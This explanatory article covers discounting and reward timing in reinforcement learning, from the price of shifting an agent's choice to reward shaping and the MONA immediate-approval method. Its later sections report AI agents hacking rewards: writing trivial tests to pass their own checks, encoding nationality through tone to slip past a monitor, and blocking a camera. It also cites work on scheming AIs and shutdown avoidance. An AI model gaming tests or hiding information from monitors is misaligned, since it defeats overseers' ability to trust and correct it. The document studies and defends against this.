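# Discounting and the timing of incentives: where a reward must be placed to change what an agent does

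## How discounting sets the price of changing a choice

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it to describe saving, borrowing and pay, and psychologists measure it in people, pigeons and rats. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, the discount is usually a single number that a programmer picks before training.

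Discounting matters to anyone who wants to change what an agent does by rewarding it. We call that party the designer (contract theory, the economics of pay and incentives, uses the word "principal"), and we call what the agent would do without intervention its default course. The designer tries to draw the agent off that course by adding an incentive, which is a reward attached to some state or action. A reward of 10 next year influences the agent less than a reward of 10 today, and how much less depends on the agent. The designer therefore has to choose the incentive's size and its place on the agent's path together.

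### Agents, rewards and value

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In each state the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy assigns an action to each state. The value of a state is the sum of the rewards the agent expects from that state onwards under its policy, with each reward multiplied by a weight that depends on its delay.

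Under exponential discounting, a reward t steps away has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. An agent with γ near 1 is patient, while an agent with γ = 0 is myopic and counts only the current step's reward. Some writing on AI alignment calls γ the "discount rate", which is confusing because economists use that name for a quantity that rises with impatience. A factor below 1 also keeps the discounted total finite over an endless future, provided that individual rewards have an upper bound (Bista, 2026, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

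The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which serves as a rough horizon. The horizon is 2 steps at γ = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Weight falls gradually, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away still has 35 per cent of its full weight, but the horizon tracks behaviour well enough to be useful. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) trained agents to gather 40 rewards from two clusters on a grid. The agents did best with a horizon of about 16 steps (γ = 0.938) when the clusters were tight and about 32 steps (γ = 0.969) when the rewards were scattered.

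Two other weightings are common in research on people. Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1+kt), where a larger k means more impatience. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives an immediate reward full weight and every later one βγ^t, where β, the present bias, is below 1. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026) describe the quasi-hyperbolic form as a prominent way to represent present-biased agents in behavioural contract theory. Under either weighting, the ranking of two rewards with fixed dates can reverse as they draw nearer. This cannot happen with exponential weights, because each passing step multiplies both by the same amount.

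A discount can reflect risk rather than taste. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) treats γ as the probability that the agent survives each step, so γ^t is the probability that it survives long enough to collect a reward t steps away. A known, constant risk therefore gives exponential discounting. If the agent is unsure how large the constant risk is, the average discount over its guesses falls more slowly at long delays, because surviving that long suggests the risk is low. If its guesses follow an exponential distribution, the average is exactly 1/(1+kt). *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) extends this to the wider family of gamma distributions, which give the same curve raised to a power.

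Poor foresight can produce the same curve without risk or impatience. *Myopia and Discounting* models agents whose estimates of future rewards are noisier the more distant the rewards are. The agents sensibly adjust these estimates towards what they would have guessed beforehand, and so act as if they discounted hyperbolically. With such agents, a designer could get some of the effect of a larger reward by making the existing one easier to foresee.

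### A fork between 6 now and 10 later

Suppose an agent can choose between a default action that gives a reward of 6 immediately and an alternative that gives nothing at first and 10 two steps later. An exponential discounter with discount factor γ compares 6 with 10γ².

At γ = 0.9 the alternative is worth 10 × 0.81 = 8.1, so the agent takes it without an added incentive. At γ = 0.5 it is worth 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, so the agent takes the default, which is worth 6. The choice switches at γ ≈ 0.77, where 10γ² = 6.

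Samiei and her co-authors give a starker example of the same kind of fork, in which the agent chooses between 10 at once and 200 four steps later. At γ = 0.4 the delayed 200 is worth 5.12, so the agent takes the 10; at γ = 0.5 it is worth 12.5, so the agent waits. Greater patience can also turn an agent away from the longer branch, as another fork in the same paper shows. One branch pays 10 at once, while the other pays 0, then 50, then −50. The second branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between roughly 0.28 and 0.72. A very impatient agent discounts the 50 too heavily to choose that branch, while a very patient one gives nearly full weight to the loss that follows. A designer therefore has to calculate the default's lead for the particular agent and path, rather than rely on knowing that the agent is "patient".

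### The price rule

Suppose the default course leads by a present value of G. The designer can place one extra reward on the alternative path, d steps from the fork. A reward of size x at that spot is worth γ^d · x to the agent when it chooses, so the agent switches if γ^d · x > G, that is, if

x > G/γ^d.

In the running example at γ = 0.5, the default leads by 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. To change the agent's choice, an added reward must be just over 3.5 if the agent gets it at once, more than 7 if it comes one step later, and more than 14 if it comes two steps later, on top of the 10 already there. With exactly 14 added, the total two steps later is 24, and a quarter of that is 6, the same as the default.

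Impatience pushes the price up in two ways. It widens the lead, because the agent thinks less of the 10, and it shrinks whatever the designer adds. For an immediate incentive only the lead matters. For a deferred one the two effects multiply:

| Discount factor γ | Default's lead G | Needed at once | Needed one step later | Needed two steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
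| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 17 | 56.7 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 59 | 590 |

The threshold for an immediate reward to change the agent's choice rises about fivefold down the table, but it can never exceed 6, the full value of the default. The threshold for a reward two steps later rises more than 260-fold and has no upper limit. An immediate reward slightly above 6 will change the choice of a myopic agent (γ = 0), but no later reward will, however large.

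The extra reward must be in a state that only the alternative reaches. If both branches reach the rewarded state after the same delay, the reward adds equally to both and doesn't change the choice; if the default gets there sooner, the reward strengthens the preference for the default. When the alternative leads to the rewarded state only with probability p, the designer must also divide by p, so a reward one step away that the agent reaches half the time has to exceed 14 instead of 7. The designer can also use several rewards, provided their combined present value exceeds G. At γ = 0.5, for example, rewards of 1.75 at once and 3.5 a step later have a combined present value of 3.5.

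The rule also assumes that one γ applies everywhere. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that nobody has established this as a general model of preference. In his counterexample, an agent walks forever along a cliff with low, middle and high paths, and can jump down but never climb back up. He assigns reasonable-looking utilities to the possible routes and shows that no three-state MDP with a fixed discount factor can reproduce them. From axioms for rational planning, he derives a discount factor that can vary by state and action, and can even temporarily exceed 1. The rule then needs a small change, with the designer dividing by the product of the discount factors along the path instead of by γ^d. The reward's placement also matters in a new way, because one step through a heavily discounted state can raise the required reward more than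 several ordinary steps.

### When rewards have a maximum size

So far the designer could always make up for delay with a larger reward, but rewards are often capped. Bird and Frug (2021), in *On-call jobs*, study an employer who can pay only a limited wage at any moment, and mention salary regulations and a team manager's periodic budget as reasons for the limit. Formal work on MDPs also usually assumes bounded rewards.

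Let M be the largest reward the designer can place on any one state. The required reward G/γ^d has to stay below M, which means that γ^d must stay above G/M. Taking logarithms gives a limit on distance:

d < ln(M/G) / ln(1/γ).

No state further away than this can carry a large enough reward. With a cap of M = 10 and G = 5, the limit in whole steps is 1 at γ = 0.5 (where the full 10 only equals G after discounting), 6 at γ = 0.9 and 68 at γ = 0.99. In the running example, with γ = 0.5, G = 3.5 and the same cap, the limit is 1.5 steps, so the reward of 7 one step later is within the cap but the 14 two steps later exceeds it.

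When γ is near 1, ln(1/γ) is close to 1−γ, so the limit is roughly the horizon 1/(1−γ) multiplied by ln(M/G). The limit therefore grows in proportion to the horizon, but only logarithmically with the cap M. For a given γ, each doubling of M adds the same number of steps, which is 1 at γ = 0.5 and between 6 and 7 at γ = 0.9. If M is smaller than G, no single reward is enough, even without delay.

The same logarithm appears in the theory of general reinforcement learning. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an effective horizon as the number of steps that hold all but a fraction ε of the total discount weight. For exponential discounting, this is ln(1/ε)/ln(1/γ), rounded up. Setting ε = G/M gives the distance limit. If G is half of M, the designer must place the reward within the steps that hold the first half of the agent's total discount weight.

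A cap on each reward restricts the designer less than a cap on the total. If the designer can give a reward of M at every step from delay d onwards, without end, those rewards are together worth Mγ^d/(1−γ). With M = 10 and G = 5, this endless series can start as late as 28 steps away at γ = 0.9, compared with 6 for a single reward, and 527 steps away at γ = 0.99, compared with 68.

### When the date of payment matters

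None of this yet makes early payment cheaper. A designer also discounts, and a payment that comes later costs less in present terms. Write γ_D for the designer's own discount factor. The smallest sufficient reward at delay d is G/γ^d, and its present cost to the designer is

G · (γ_D/γ)^d.

If the designer and agent discount at the same rate, the fraction is 1 and the cost is G at every delay. In the running example, a reward of 3.5 now, 7 in one step or 14 in two steps costs a designer with γ_D = 0.5 the same 3.5. The timing doesn't matter as long as there is no cap and the agent trusts the offer. Bird and Frug find the same in continuous time. If the employer and worker have equal discount rates and the worker cannot hide opportunities to work, postponing pay within the wage limit changes neither the employer's profit nor the worker's incentives.

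Suppose instead that the designer is more patient than the agent, with γ_D = 0.9 against the agent's 0.5. The fraction is now 1.8, so each step of delay raises the designer's cost by 80 per cent. A reward of 14 in two steps costs the designer 11.34 in present terms, compared with 3.5 for paying at once. Deferral saves money if the designer is less patient than the agent. With γ_D = 0.4, the same 14 costs only 2.24 in present terms.

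The cap favours early payment even when both parties discount in the same way. Delaying a reward doesn't change its present cost, but it raises the nominal amount required, and the cap applies to the nominal amount.

Suppose the agent has γ = 0.5 and only a 0.8 chance of surviving each step, so its effective discount factor is 0.4. The 10 is now worth 1.6, the lead grows to 4.4, and the reward needed two steps out rises to 27.5. But the designer pays this only if the agent survives both steps, which happens 64 per cent of the time. For a designer with γ_D = 0.5, the expected present cost is 27.5 × 0.64 × 0.25 = 4.4, the same as for an immediate reward. The risk of death alone therefore makes neither timing cheaper on average. It favours immediate rewards if 27.5 is above the cap, or if the designer must pay in advance and cannot recover the money.

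An agent's doubt that a promised reward will arrive has no such offset. Fedus et al. imagine a stranger who offers a million dollars now or 1.1 million tomorrow. Many people take the million, and even someone with no impatience is right to do so if they put the chance of the stranger keeping his word below 91 per cent. In the fork example, an agent with γ = 0.5 that gives a promise a 70 per cent chance of being kept needs an offer of 20 two steps later instead of 14. An honest designer will pay all 20, which is a present cost of 5 at γ_D = 0.5, whereas an immediate reward of 3.5 would have been enough.

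This problem is central to proposals for paying AI systems to cooperate. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers offers to AI systems that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to seize control. Such a system may doubt that anyone will pay it. A larger offer can compensate for that doubt, but the essay warns that an implausibly large one might be less credible. If the AI's confidence in being paid falls faster than the offer rises, raising the offer makes it worth less to the AI, so distrust itself limits how much an offer can be worth. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that the extra payment needed to offset distrust can use up whatever both sides stood to gain, and leans towards short-term payouts that the AI can verify and humans cannot take back.

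Redwood Research also favours immediate payouts where the AI can show improved behaviour straight away. For AI systems that discount little, however, it expects most of the money to sit in escrow until people can judge whether the AI kept its side of the deal. *Only Time Will Tell* (Inderst and Opp, 2019) weighs this benefit of waiting for better evidence against the cost of delaying an impatient agent's pay.

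## Making an impatient agent act like a patient one

A single reward of the right size changes one choice, but an agent that meets many forks may need many such rewards. The designer may want rewards that make an impatient agent choose as a patient one would at every fork. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that such rewards always exist in an MDP with finitely many states and actions. Their paper is mainly about the tendency of many goals to favour keeping options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown, but they also work out how optimal behaviour depends on the discount factor.

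### Where patience makes a difference

For a given set of rewards, the optimal policies change only at particular values of γ. Turner and colleagues call these changes optimal policy shifts. The running example has one at γ ≈ 0.77, but some forks can't have one under any rewards. Theorem 5.3 in the paper's December 2020 version gives the exact condition for a shift to be possible in environments without chance events, where rewards are attached to states. It means that γ can matter at a fork only if some set of rewards makes the agent choose there between a smaller early reward and a larger late one.

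The condition involves two states, Early and Detour, that the agent can step to from the fork. Detour must lead to a further state, Late, that the agent cannot reach from Early in one step. It must also be true that either the agent cannot step directly from the fork to Late, or an agent at Early can neither stay there nor step to Detour.

The second requirement rules out cases in which the agent has no reason to wait. Suppose the agent can step straight to Late and can also stay at Early forever. A myopic agent picks Early because its reward is higher than Detour's. A patient agent would go through Detour only if the rewards along that route averaged at least as much as Early's. But Detour's own reward is lower than Early's, so the agent would do even better by skipping Detour and stepping straight to Late. Detour is therefore not the best choice at any γ.

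In the extreme case, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step and stay there. It then goes to the state with the highest reward and remains there, however patient it is. To move it to a different state, a designer only has to raise that state's reward above all the others, and doesn't need to know the discount factor γ.

Where the condition does hold, a small example from the paper shows which early rewards make an impatient agent choose differently from a patient one. The agent can take an early reward, or pass it up and get a reward of 1 one step later. When it chooses, it values the later reward at only γ, so it takes any early reward between γ and 1, while a patient agent would wait. This range is 0.9 to 1 when γ = 0.9 and widens to 0.5 to 1 when γ = 0.5.

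The choice can also switch back as γ rises, as it did in the earlier fork with a gain of 50 followed by a loss of 50. In one case from the proof of the theorem, Early gives a reward of 0.1 and leads after two steps to Late, where the agent can receive a reward of 1 at every step forever. Detour gives no reward and leads to Late after one step, but the agent can stay there for only one step. Early is worth 0.1 + γ²/(1−γ) and Detour is worth γ. These values are equal at γ ≈ 0.115, where the agent switches to Detour, as noted in the proof, and again at γ ≈ 0.435, where it switches back to Early. Above 0.435, the endless rewards are worth enough to the agent to justify the longer wait.

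### Blackwell optimality

Such reversals eventually stop as γ approaches 1. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates the classical result that the discount factors from 0 up to 1 divide into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every γ above some threshold below 1, so "acting like a patient agent" can be defined as following such a policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) explains why every finite MDP has at least one Blackwell-optimal policy, and adds that these policies also earn the highest average reward per step. In the running example, taking the alternative is Blackwell-optimal, with a threshold of 0.77.

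Someone training an agent could in principle just set γ above the threshold, but this is hard in practice. In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) trained agents to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with discount factors between 0.9 and 1, and scored them on total undiscounted reward. Scores improved as γ rose to about 0.99, then fell, which they attribute to noise in the learning process.

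A γ below the threshold can also reduce the agent's total reward. In a grid world from the same paper, each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, except in a puddle along the way, where each step gives −0.5. The best route has a total of −6.5. With γ below about 0.7, the agent prefers to stay in the puddle and ends with −11. So designers can't always make an agent as patient as they would like, even when they built it. With a person or an animal, the designer has no such setting to change.

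### Transferring behaviour between discount factors

Let γ be the discount factor of the patient agent that the designer wants to imitate, and γ* that of the actual agent. Turner and colleagues prove (Proposition E.30 in the final version) that for any rewards R, and any γ and γ* strictly between 0 and 1, there are rewards R' that give the agent with γ* the same optimal policies, and the same optimal value in every state, as R gives the agent with γ.

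The new rewards are easiest to find when they can depend on actions. Let V(s) be the optimal value of state s for the patient agent, and let E[V(s')] be the expected value of the next state after an action. The patient agent rates action a in state s at

R(s,a) + γ · E[V(s')].

The impatient agent would rate it the same if its own reward R' satisfied

R'(s,a) + γ* · E[V(s')] = R(s,a) + γ · E[V(s')],

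which rearranges to

R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + (γ − γ*) · E[V(s')].

The added term rewards the agent now for the part of the future value that it would otherwise ignore. The impatient agent then rates every action in every state as the patient agent does, so the two agree on which action is best and how much worse each of the others is.

The proof in the paper's appendix uses rewards on states, which cannot depend on what the agent does next. It sets

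R'(s) = V(s) − γ* · max E[V(s')],

where the maximum is over actions. The original rewards satisfy the same equation with γ in place of γ*, so subtracting one from the other gives R'(s) = R(s) + (γ − γ*) · max E[V(s')]. This is the action-based formula with the best action filled in. The two versions pay the same as long as the agent acts optimally. If it strays, the state-based version still pays the full bonus, and only the agent's own regard for the next state holds it on course. The best action's lead over the others is then γ*/γ times what it was for the patient agent, or 56 per cent when γ = 0.9 and γ* = 0.5. At γ* = 0 the lead disappears, which is why the proposition leaves that case out; the action-based formula still works there, and is the basis for training an AI system on immediate approval.

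The result also applies when the designer wants a patient agent to act impatiently. The added term is then negative and penalizes future value.

Rewards can therefore make an impatient agent follow any policy that they can make a patient one follow. If some set of rewards makes a policy strictly optimal at one discount factor, then for each other discount factor there is also a set that makes it strictly optimal. Discounting affects which rewards are needed and how large they must be.

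Tessler and Mannor prove a similar theorem for tasks with a fixed number of steps, in which the patient agent may have γ = 1. Their substitute reward may have to depend on the time as well as the state, because the best action can change as the deadline approaches. They also learn the substitute from experience by fitting rewards whose discounted totals rank the agent's past attempts in the same order as the true totals. On Hopper, this method improved results at the discount factors that were too low, but did not remove the instability above 0.99.

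### What the transfer costs

Suppose the designer wants an agent with γ* = 0.5 to act in the running example like one with γ = 0.9. Then γ − γ* = 0.4, and each step earns a bonus of 0.4 times the value of what comes next:

| Step on the alternative path | Original reward | Value from here at γ = 0.9 | Bonus | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 8.1 | 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Second | 0 | 9 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 4 |
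| Third | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If the rewards are placed on states, the three states of the path have rewards of 3.6, 4 and 10. Their values to the impatient agent are 10 for the last, 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 for the middle and 3.6 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.1 for the first, the same as for the patient agent. Nothing follows the default, so its value is still 6, and the agent now prefers the alternative by 2.1.

The designer gives out a total reward of 17.6 along the path, of which 7.6 is new. The price rule requires only one extra reward, of just over 3.5, at the first step. At the fork, the two bonuses are together worth 3.6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.6 to the impatient agent. Of this, 3.5 cancels the default's lead, and the other 2.1 gives the impatient agent the same margin in favour of the alternative as the patient agent has.

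A designer who cares only about which option the agent chooses can avoid the extra 2.1 by copying a less patient agent. An agent with γ just above 0.77 still takes the alternative, though it barely prefers it. Transferring its behaviour takes bonuses of about 2.1 and 2.7, which together are worth 3.5 to the impatient agent at the fork, the same as the single bonus.

The larger scheme is justified when the path has further forks. Suppose that after the first step the agent can leave the path and collect 6 immediately. The impatient agent values staying at 0.5 × 10 = 5, so it would take the single payment of 3.5, then leave and collect the 6, and the designer's payment would achieve nothing. Under the transfer, the second bonus, which had no effect in the original example, raises the value of staying to 9, so the agent stays, as the patient agent would.

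The bonuses can grow large when rewards never end. If the patient agent earns 1 at every step forever, its value is 1/(1−γ), and the impatient agent needs (1−γ*)/(1−γ) per step to have the same value. This is the ratio of the two horizons. With γ* = 0.5, it is 5 when γ = 0.9 and 50 when γ = 0.99. If rewards are capped, the designer may not be able to give that much. However, subtracting a constant from every reward in an endless problem doesn't change any choice, so the bonuses only have to cover differences between states.

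### Potential-based shaping

Programmers often add rewards to help an agent learn, a practice called reward shaping. They hope to leave the best policy unchanged, but the added rewards can change it. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles near the start. In Klassen's simplified version, each step has a reward of −1 and a step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. The agent therefore gains 2 by stepping forward and loses 1 by stepping back, so it gains 1 from each round trip and can repeat the trip forever.

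Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s'. A step back now costs the agent the potential that it gained by going forward. With this form the optimal policies stay the same whatever potential the designer chooses. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other bonus on transitions can change the optimal policy in some MDP (apart from rescaling the original reward).

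The reason is that the potentials of the intermediate states cancel when the bonuses are added up, leaving a discounted sum of γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) over T steps. The start s₀ is the same for every policy, and the term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes if the final state has zero potential or if the potentials are bounded and the task never ends. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, single steps around a loop can still earn a positive bonus, but collecting bonuses by looping cannot raise the agent's discounted total.

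The cancellation works only if the γ in the bonus is the agent's own. Suppose the designer computes the bonus with γ but the agent discounts with γ*. The bonus then splits into two parts:

γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ*Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ − γ*)Φ(s').

The part in brackets is a proper shaping bonus for this agent, so it has no effect on its choices. Only the remaining term, (γ − γ*)Φ(s'), affects them. If Φ is the patient agent's value function V, this term is exactly the transfer term. An impatient agent therefore acts patiently if it is shaped with the patient agent's discount factor and values.

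Potential-based shaping also requires much less total reward. In the running example, the potential is 8.1 at the fork, then 9, then 10, and 0 at the end. Each step along the alternative now has a total reward of zero, including the last, where a bonus of −10 cancels the original 10. The default has a total of 6 − 8.1 = −2.1. The agent still prefers the alternative by 2.1, as it did under the transfer, but receives a total of zero instead of 17.6. The difference comes from subtracting Φ(s), which depends only on the agent's current state and so doesn't affect what it does next. A programmer can impose such deductions freely, but an employee who could take the 6 and leave would have no reason to accept them.

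A mismatch can also do harm. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyzes a navigation task in which the potential is minus the remaining distance to the goal, divided by the starting distance, and the bonus uses γ = 0.99. Without discounting, the leftover is −0.01 times the potential, which is a small positive reward at every step spent away from the goal. An agent that stays as far away as it started can collect a total of 3.24 over the task's limit of 324 steps.

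An agent less patient than the bonus was designed for has the opposite problem. The grid contains lava, which ends the episode, and a final state has zero potential whether the agent has won or died. Halfway to the goal by straight-line distance, stepping into the lava earns a shaping bonus of 0.5, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. This doesn't affect an agent with γ = 0.99, because the bonuses on either route have the same discounted total and only the task's own reward separates them. A very impatient agent gives most weight to the immediate bonus, so it will step into the lava unless the task penalises death heavily enough.

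### When the designer can only estimate the values

The transfer needs V, the patient agent's values, but a designer who knows V exactly already knows the best action in every state. The formula is more useful if a rough estimate of V is enough. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan study this case in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They lower the agent's discount factor from γ to γ*, add (γ − γ*)h(s') to its reward, where h is a guess at V, and raise γ* back towards γ as the agent gains experience.

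If h equals V, the agent loses nothing by using the shorter horizon. If h is off by at most ε in every state, the best policy under the new rewards falls short of the true optimum by at most ε(1−γ*)²/(1−γ)². For γ = 0.9, this bound is 25ε when γ* = 0.5 and 4ε when γ* = 0.8, so h must be more accurate when the gap between the discount factors is larger. These are worst-case bounds, and in the running example the agent would still take the alternative if both bonuses were a third too small.

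An error in the guess at V does no harm if it is the same in every state. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of ten states, where the best policy at γ = 0.9 is always to move right. When they halved the discount factor and added no bonus, the agent acted myopically. They then used the values of a policy that moves at random as the guess at V. This random policy is worse from the starting state than the myopic one, but using its values restored the best policy because they rise and fall along the chain as the true values do. Using the myopic policy's values did not restore the best policy.

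They also tested the method on simulated robots, with 30 runs per setting. It generally learned faster than the same algorithm without the bonus, though on one robot the gain was small and on another it may have settled on a worse solution. Ordinary potential-based shaping at the full discount factor did worse than no shaping at all. They say this is because shaping changed the scale of the rewards, to which the algorithm is sensitive, and left the agent with the same long horizon to learn over.

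## Training an AI system on immediate approval

Later rewards don't affect what a myopic agent (γ = 0) does, so the designer has to attach the incentive to the action itself. If the agent's behaviour is to serve a long-term purpose, whoever scores its actions has to estimate their later effects and include them in the score. This makes more work for the scorer but gives them control, because the agent has no reason to prepare ways of earning reward that the scorer wouldn't recognise as useful.

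### Rewards from human trainers

Before this practice was used in AI safety, several projects had a person watch an agent and teach it with rewards and punishments, for instance by pressing one of two keys on a keyboard. Knox and Stone (2012) asked in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* which discount factor, γ, makes such an agent best at the task its trainer has in mind. They noticed that earlier projects had all discounted heavily. Most used a γ between 0.7 and 0.9, and their own system, TAMER, used 0. The one apparent exception used 0.99 with steps of 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only 13 per cent of its weight. Knox and Stone (2014) report in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that programmers who write the reward function themselves rarely set γ below 0.9.

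Their explanation is that people praise more than they punish. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 gave more reward than punishment in total, including eight whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines in a game. If the task ends at a goal, this creates "positive circuits", loops that earn more reward than punishment each time round. A loop that averages a reward of 0.5 per step is worth 0.5/(1−γ) to the agent, which is 50 at γ = 0.99 and has no limit at γ = 1. Reaching the goal ends the reward, so an agent with γ close to 1 keeps circling instead.

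In their first test, Knox and Stone trained agents on the car task at different discount factors, using reward models learned from 19 trainers. At γ = 1 all 19 agents ended with the worst possible score, and at 0.99 only one did better. These agents collected more predicted praise than agents with low discount factors but did worse at the task. However, the trainers had all been teaching a myopic agent, which may have influenced how they gave rewards.

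They therefore had 42 people each train an agent live on a small grid, with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success fell as γ rose. The difference between 0 and 1 was clear (p = 0.0006), while the difference between 0 and 0.7 could have been chance (p = 0.44), which is unsurprising with seven to ten people per setting. In 35 of the 42 cases, the trainer's rewards contained at least one positive circuit.

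Another problem is that the rewards a person gives may already include foresight. Suppose a trainer scores each step of the alternative path in the running example by what it will lead to, at γ = 0.9. The scores are 8.1, 9 and 10. A myopic agent values each step at exactly its score. An agent that also discounts at 0.9 values the path at 8.1 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.81 × 10 = 24.3, which is three times its true value, because it counts the final 10 at every step.

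A high discount factor can still work if the task never ends. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone moved the agent back to the start whenever it reached the goal, so that reaching it no longer cut off further rewards. Agents with γ = 0.99 then learned well. They could also learn where the goal was, instead of just the steps towards it, which helps if the usual route becomes blocked. But when the agent mainly updated its estimates for states near its own position, as many algorithms do, the trainers' tendency to give more positive than negative reward caused problems again.

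### How MONA works

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses immediate approval to train AI systems that people may find hard to supervise. It addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour that its designers would reject if they understood it. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two actions that only work together, such as blocking a sensor and later exploiting the gap. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and correcting the reward, but this fails if the agent's plans are too complicated for them to follow.

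In Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), the agent first works through a task as usual. Each action then receives a score with two parts, the immediate reward and an approval reward for how much the action seems to improve the agent's prospects. The approval comes from an overseer, which can be a person, a model of human preferences or another AI system. The overseer must judge the action without seeing its results. Before the training update, the algorithm splits the task into one-step tasks, so that each action becomes more or less likely based only on its own score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the rewards of later actions would also count.

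When an AI system is trained on immediate approval, an action that prepares a hack earns only the approval the overseer gives it at the time. Blocking a sensor looks pointless or odd in most tasks, so it should score lower than an ordinary step even if the overseer doesn't know its purpose. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram of the training process to prove that the agent has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but not later ones.

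### Three experiments

The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the coding task, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to solve it. A separate copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness. The program's reward was the share of the ten tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The highest score for test quality gave a reward of 0.1, the same as passing one more test. An agent that counts both rewards can therefore increase its total by writing tests that are easy to pass.

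After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more of the reward used in training but did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

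Trivial tests are still valid and correct, so it isn't obvious why the MONA agent didn't write them too. Filan asked Lindner, one of MONA's developers, about this in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. Lindner thinks the scoring model, though instructed to check correctness, also scored more thorough tests somewhat higher. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removes the reward for preparing a hack but doesn't penalise the preparation, so it needs an overseer who at least slightly prefers the honest action.

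The loan task tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. The model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any hint of the applicant's nationality in the summary. In the invented data, accepting Welsh applicants and rejecting English ones was always marked as correct, while the applicant's cash flow indicated the correct answer only 70 per cent of the time. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

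Over five runs of each method, the MONA agents reached roughly that level. The ordinary agents exceeded it with almost no penalties from the monitor, because they had learned to signal nationality through tone. For example, their summaries described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, and an otherwise identical English applicant as having very little disposable income. When the researchers changed the nationalities but kept the correct answers, the ordinary agents' scores dropped sharply and the MONA agents' scores hardly changed.

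The monitor seems to have made little difference. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still relied on tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The camera task used a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected one going in. An agent that first blocked the camera with a box could push in both. The reward for the second box offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps, and episodes lasted at most 50, so a patient agent has good reason to block the camera.

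Here the approval came from the value function of a policy that did the task as intended, sometimes with random errors added. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from one (MONA) to the whole episode. With accurate approval, the one-step agent did the task as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. With larger errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good results without hacking. The range of safe horizons was wider when the agent needed more boxes to block the camera. MONA also corrected an agent that had learned the hack before training began, so it does more than stop agents from discovering hacks.

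The horizons in this experiment are cut-offs rather than discount factors. A large enough reward can overcome any discount factor above zero, as the price rule shows, but a reward beyond a cut-off doesn't count, however large it is. An agent can still find a longer hack if the hack's early stages happen to bring high rewards within the cut-off.

### Approval as an estimate of future value

At γ* = 0, the transfer formula becomes

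R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · E[V(s')].

The added term is all the reward the patient agent expects after the current step, and MONA replaces it with the overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the myopic agent acts optimally if the approval exactly equals this term. If the approval is instead the future value under some expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state, because it picks the best next action given how the expert would continue. It can therefore do better than an agent that imitates the expert, but all its foresight comes from the overseer's estimate of future value.

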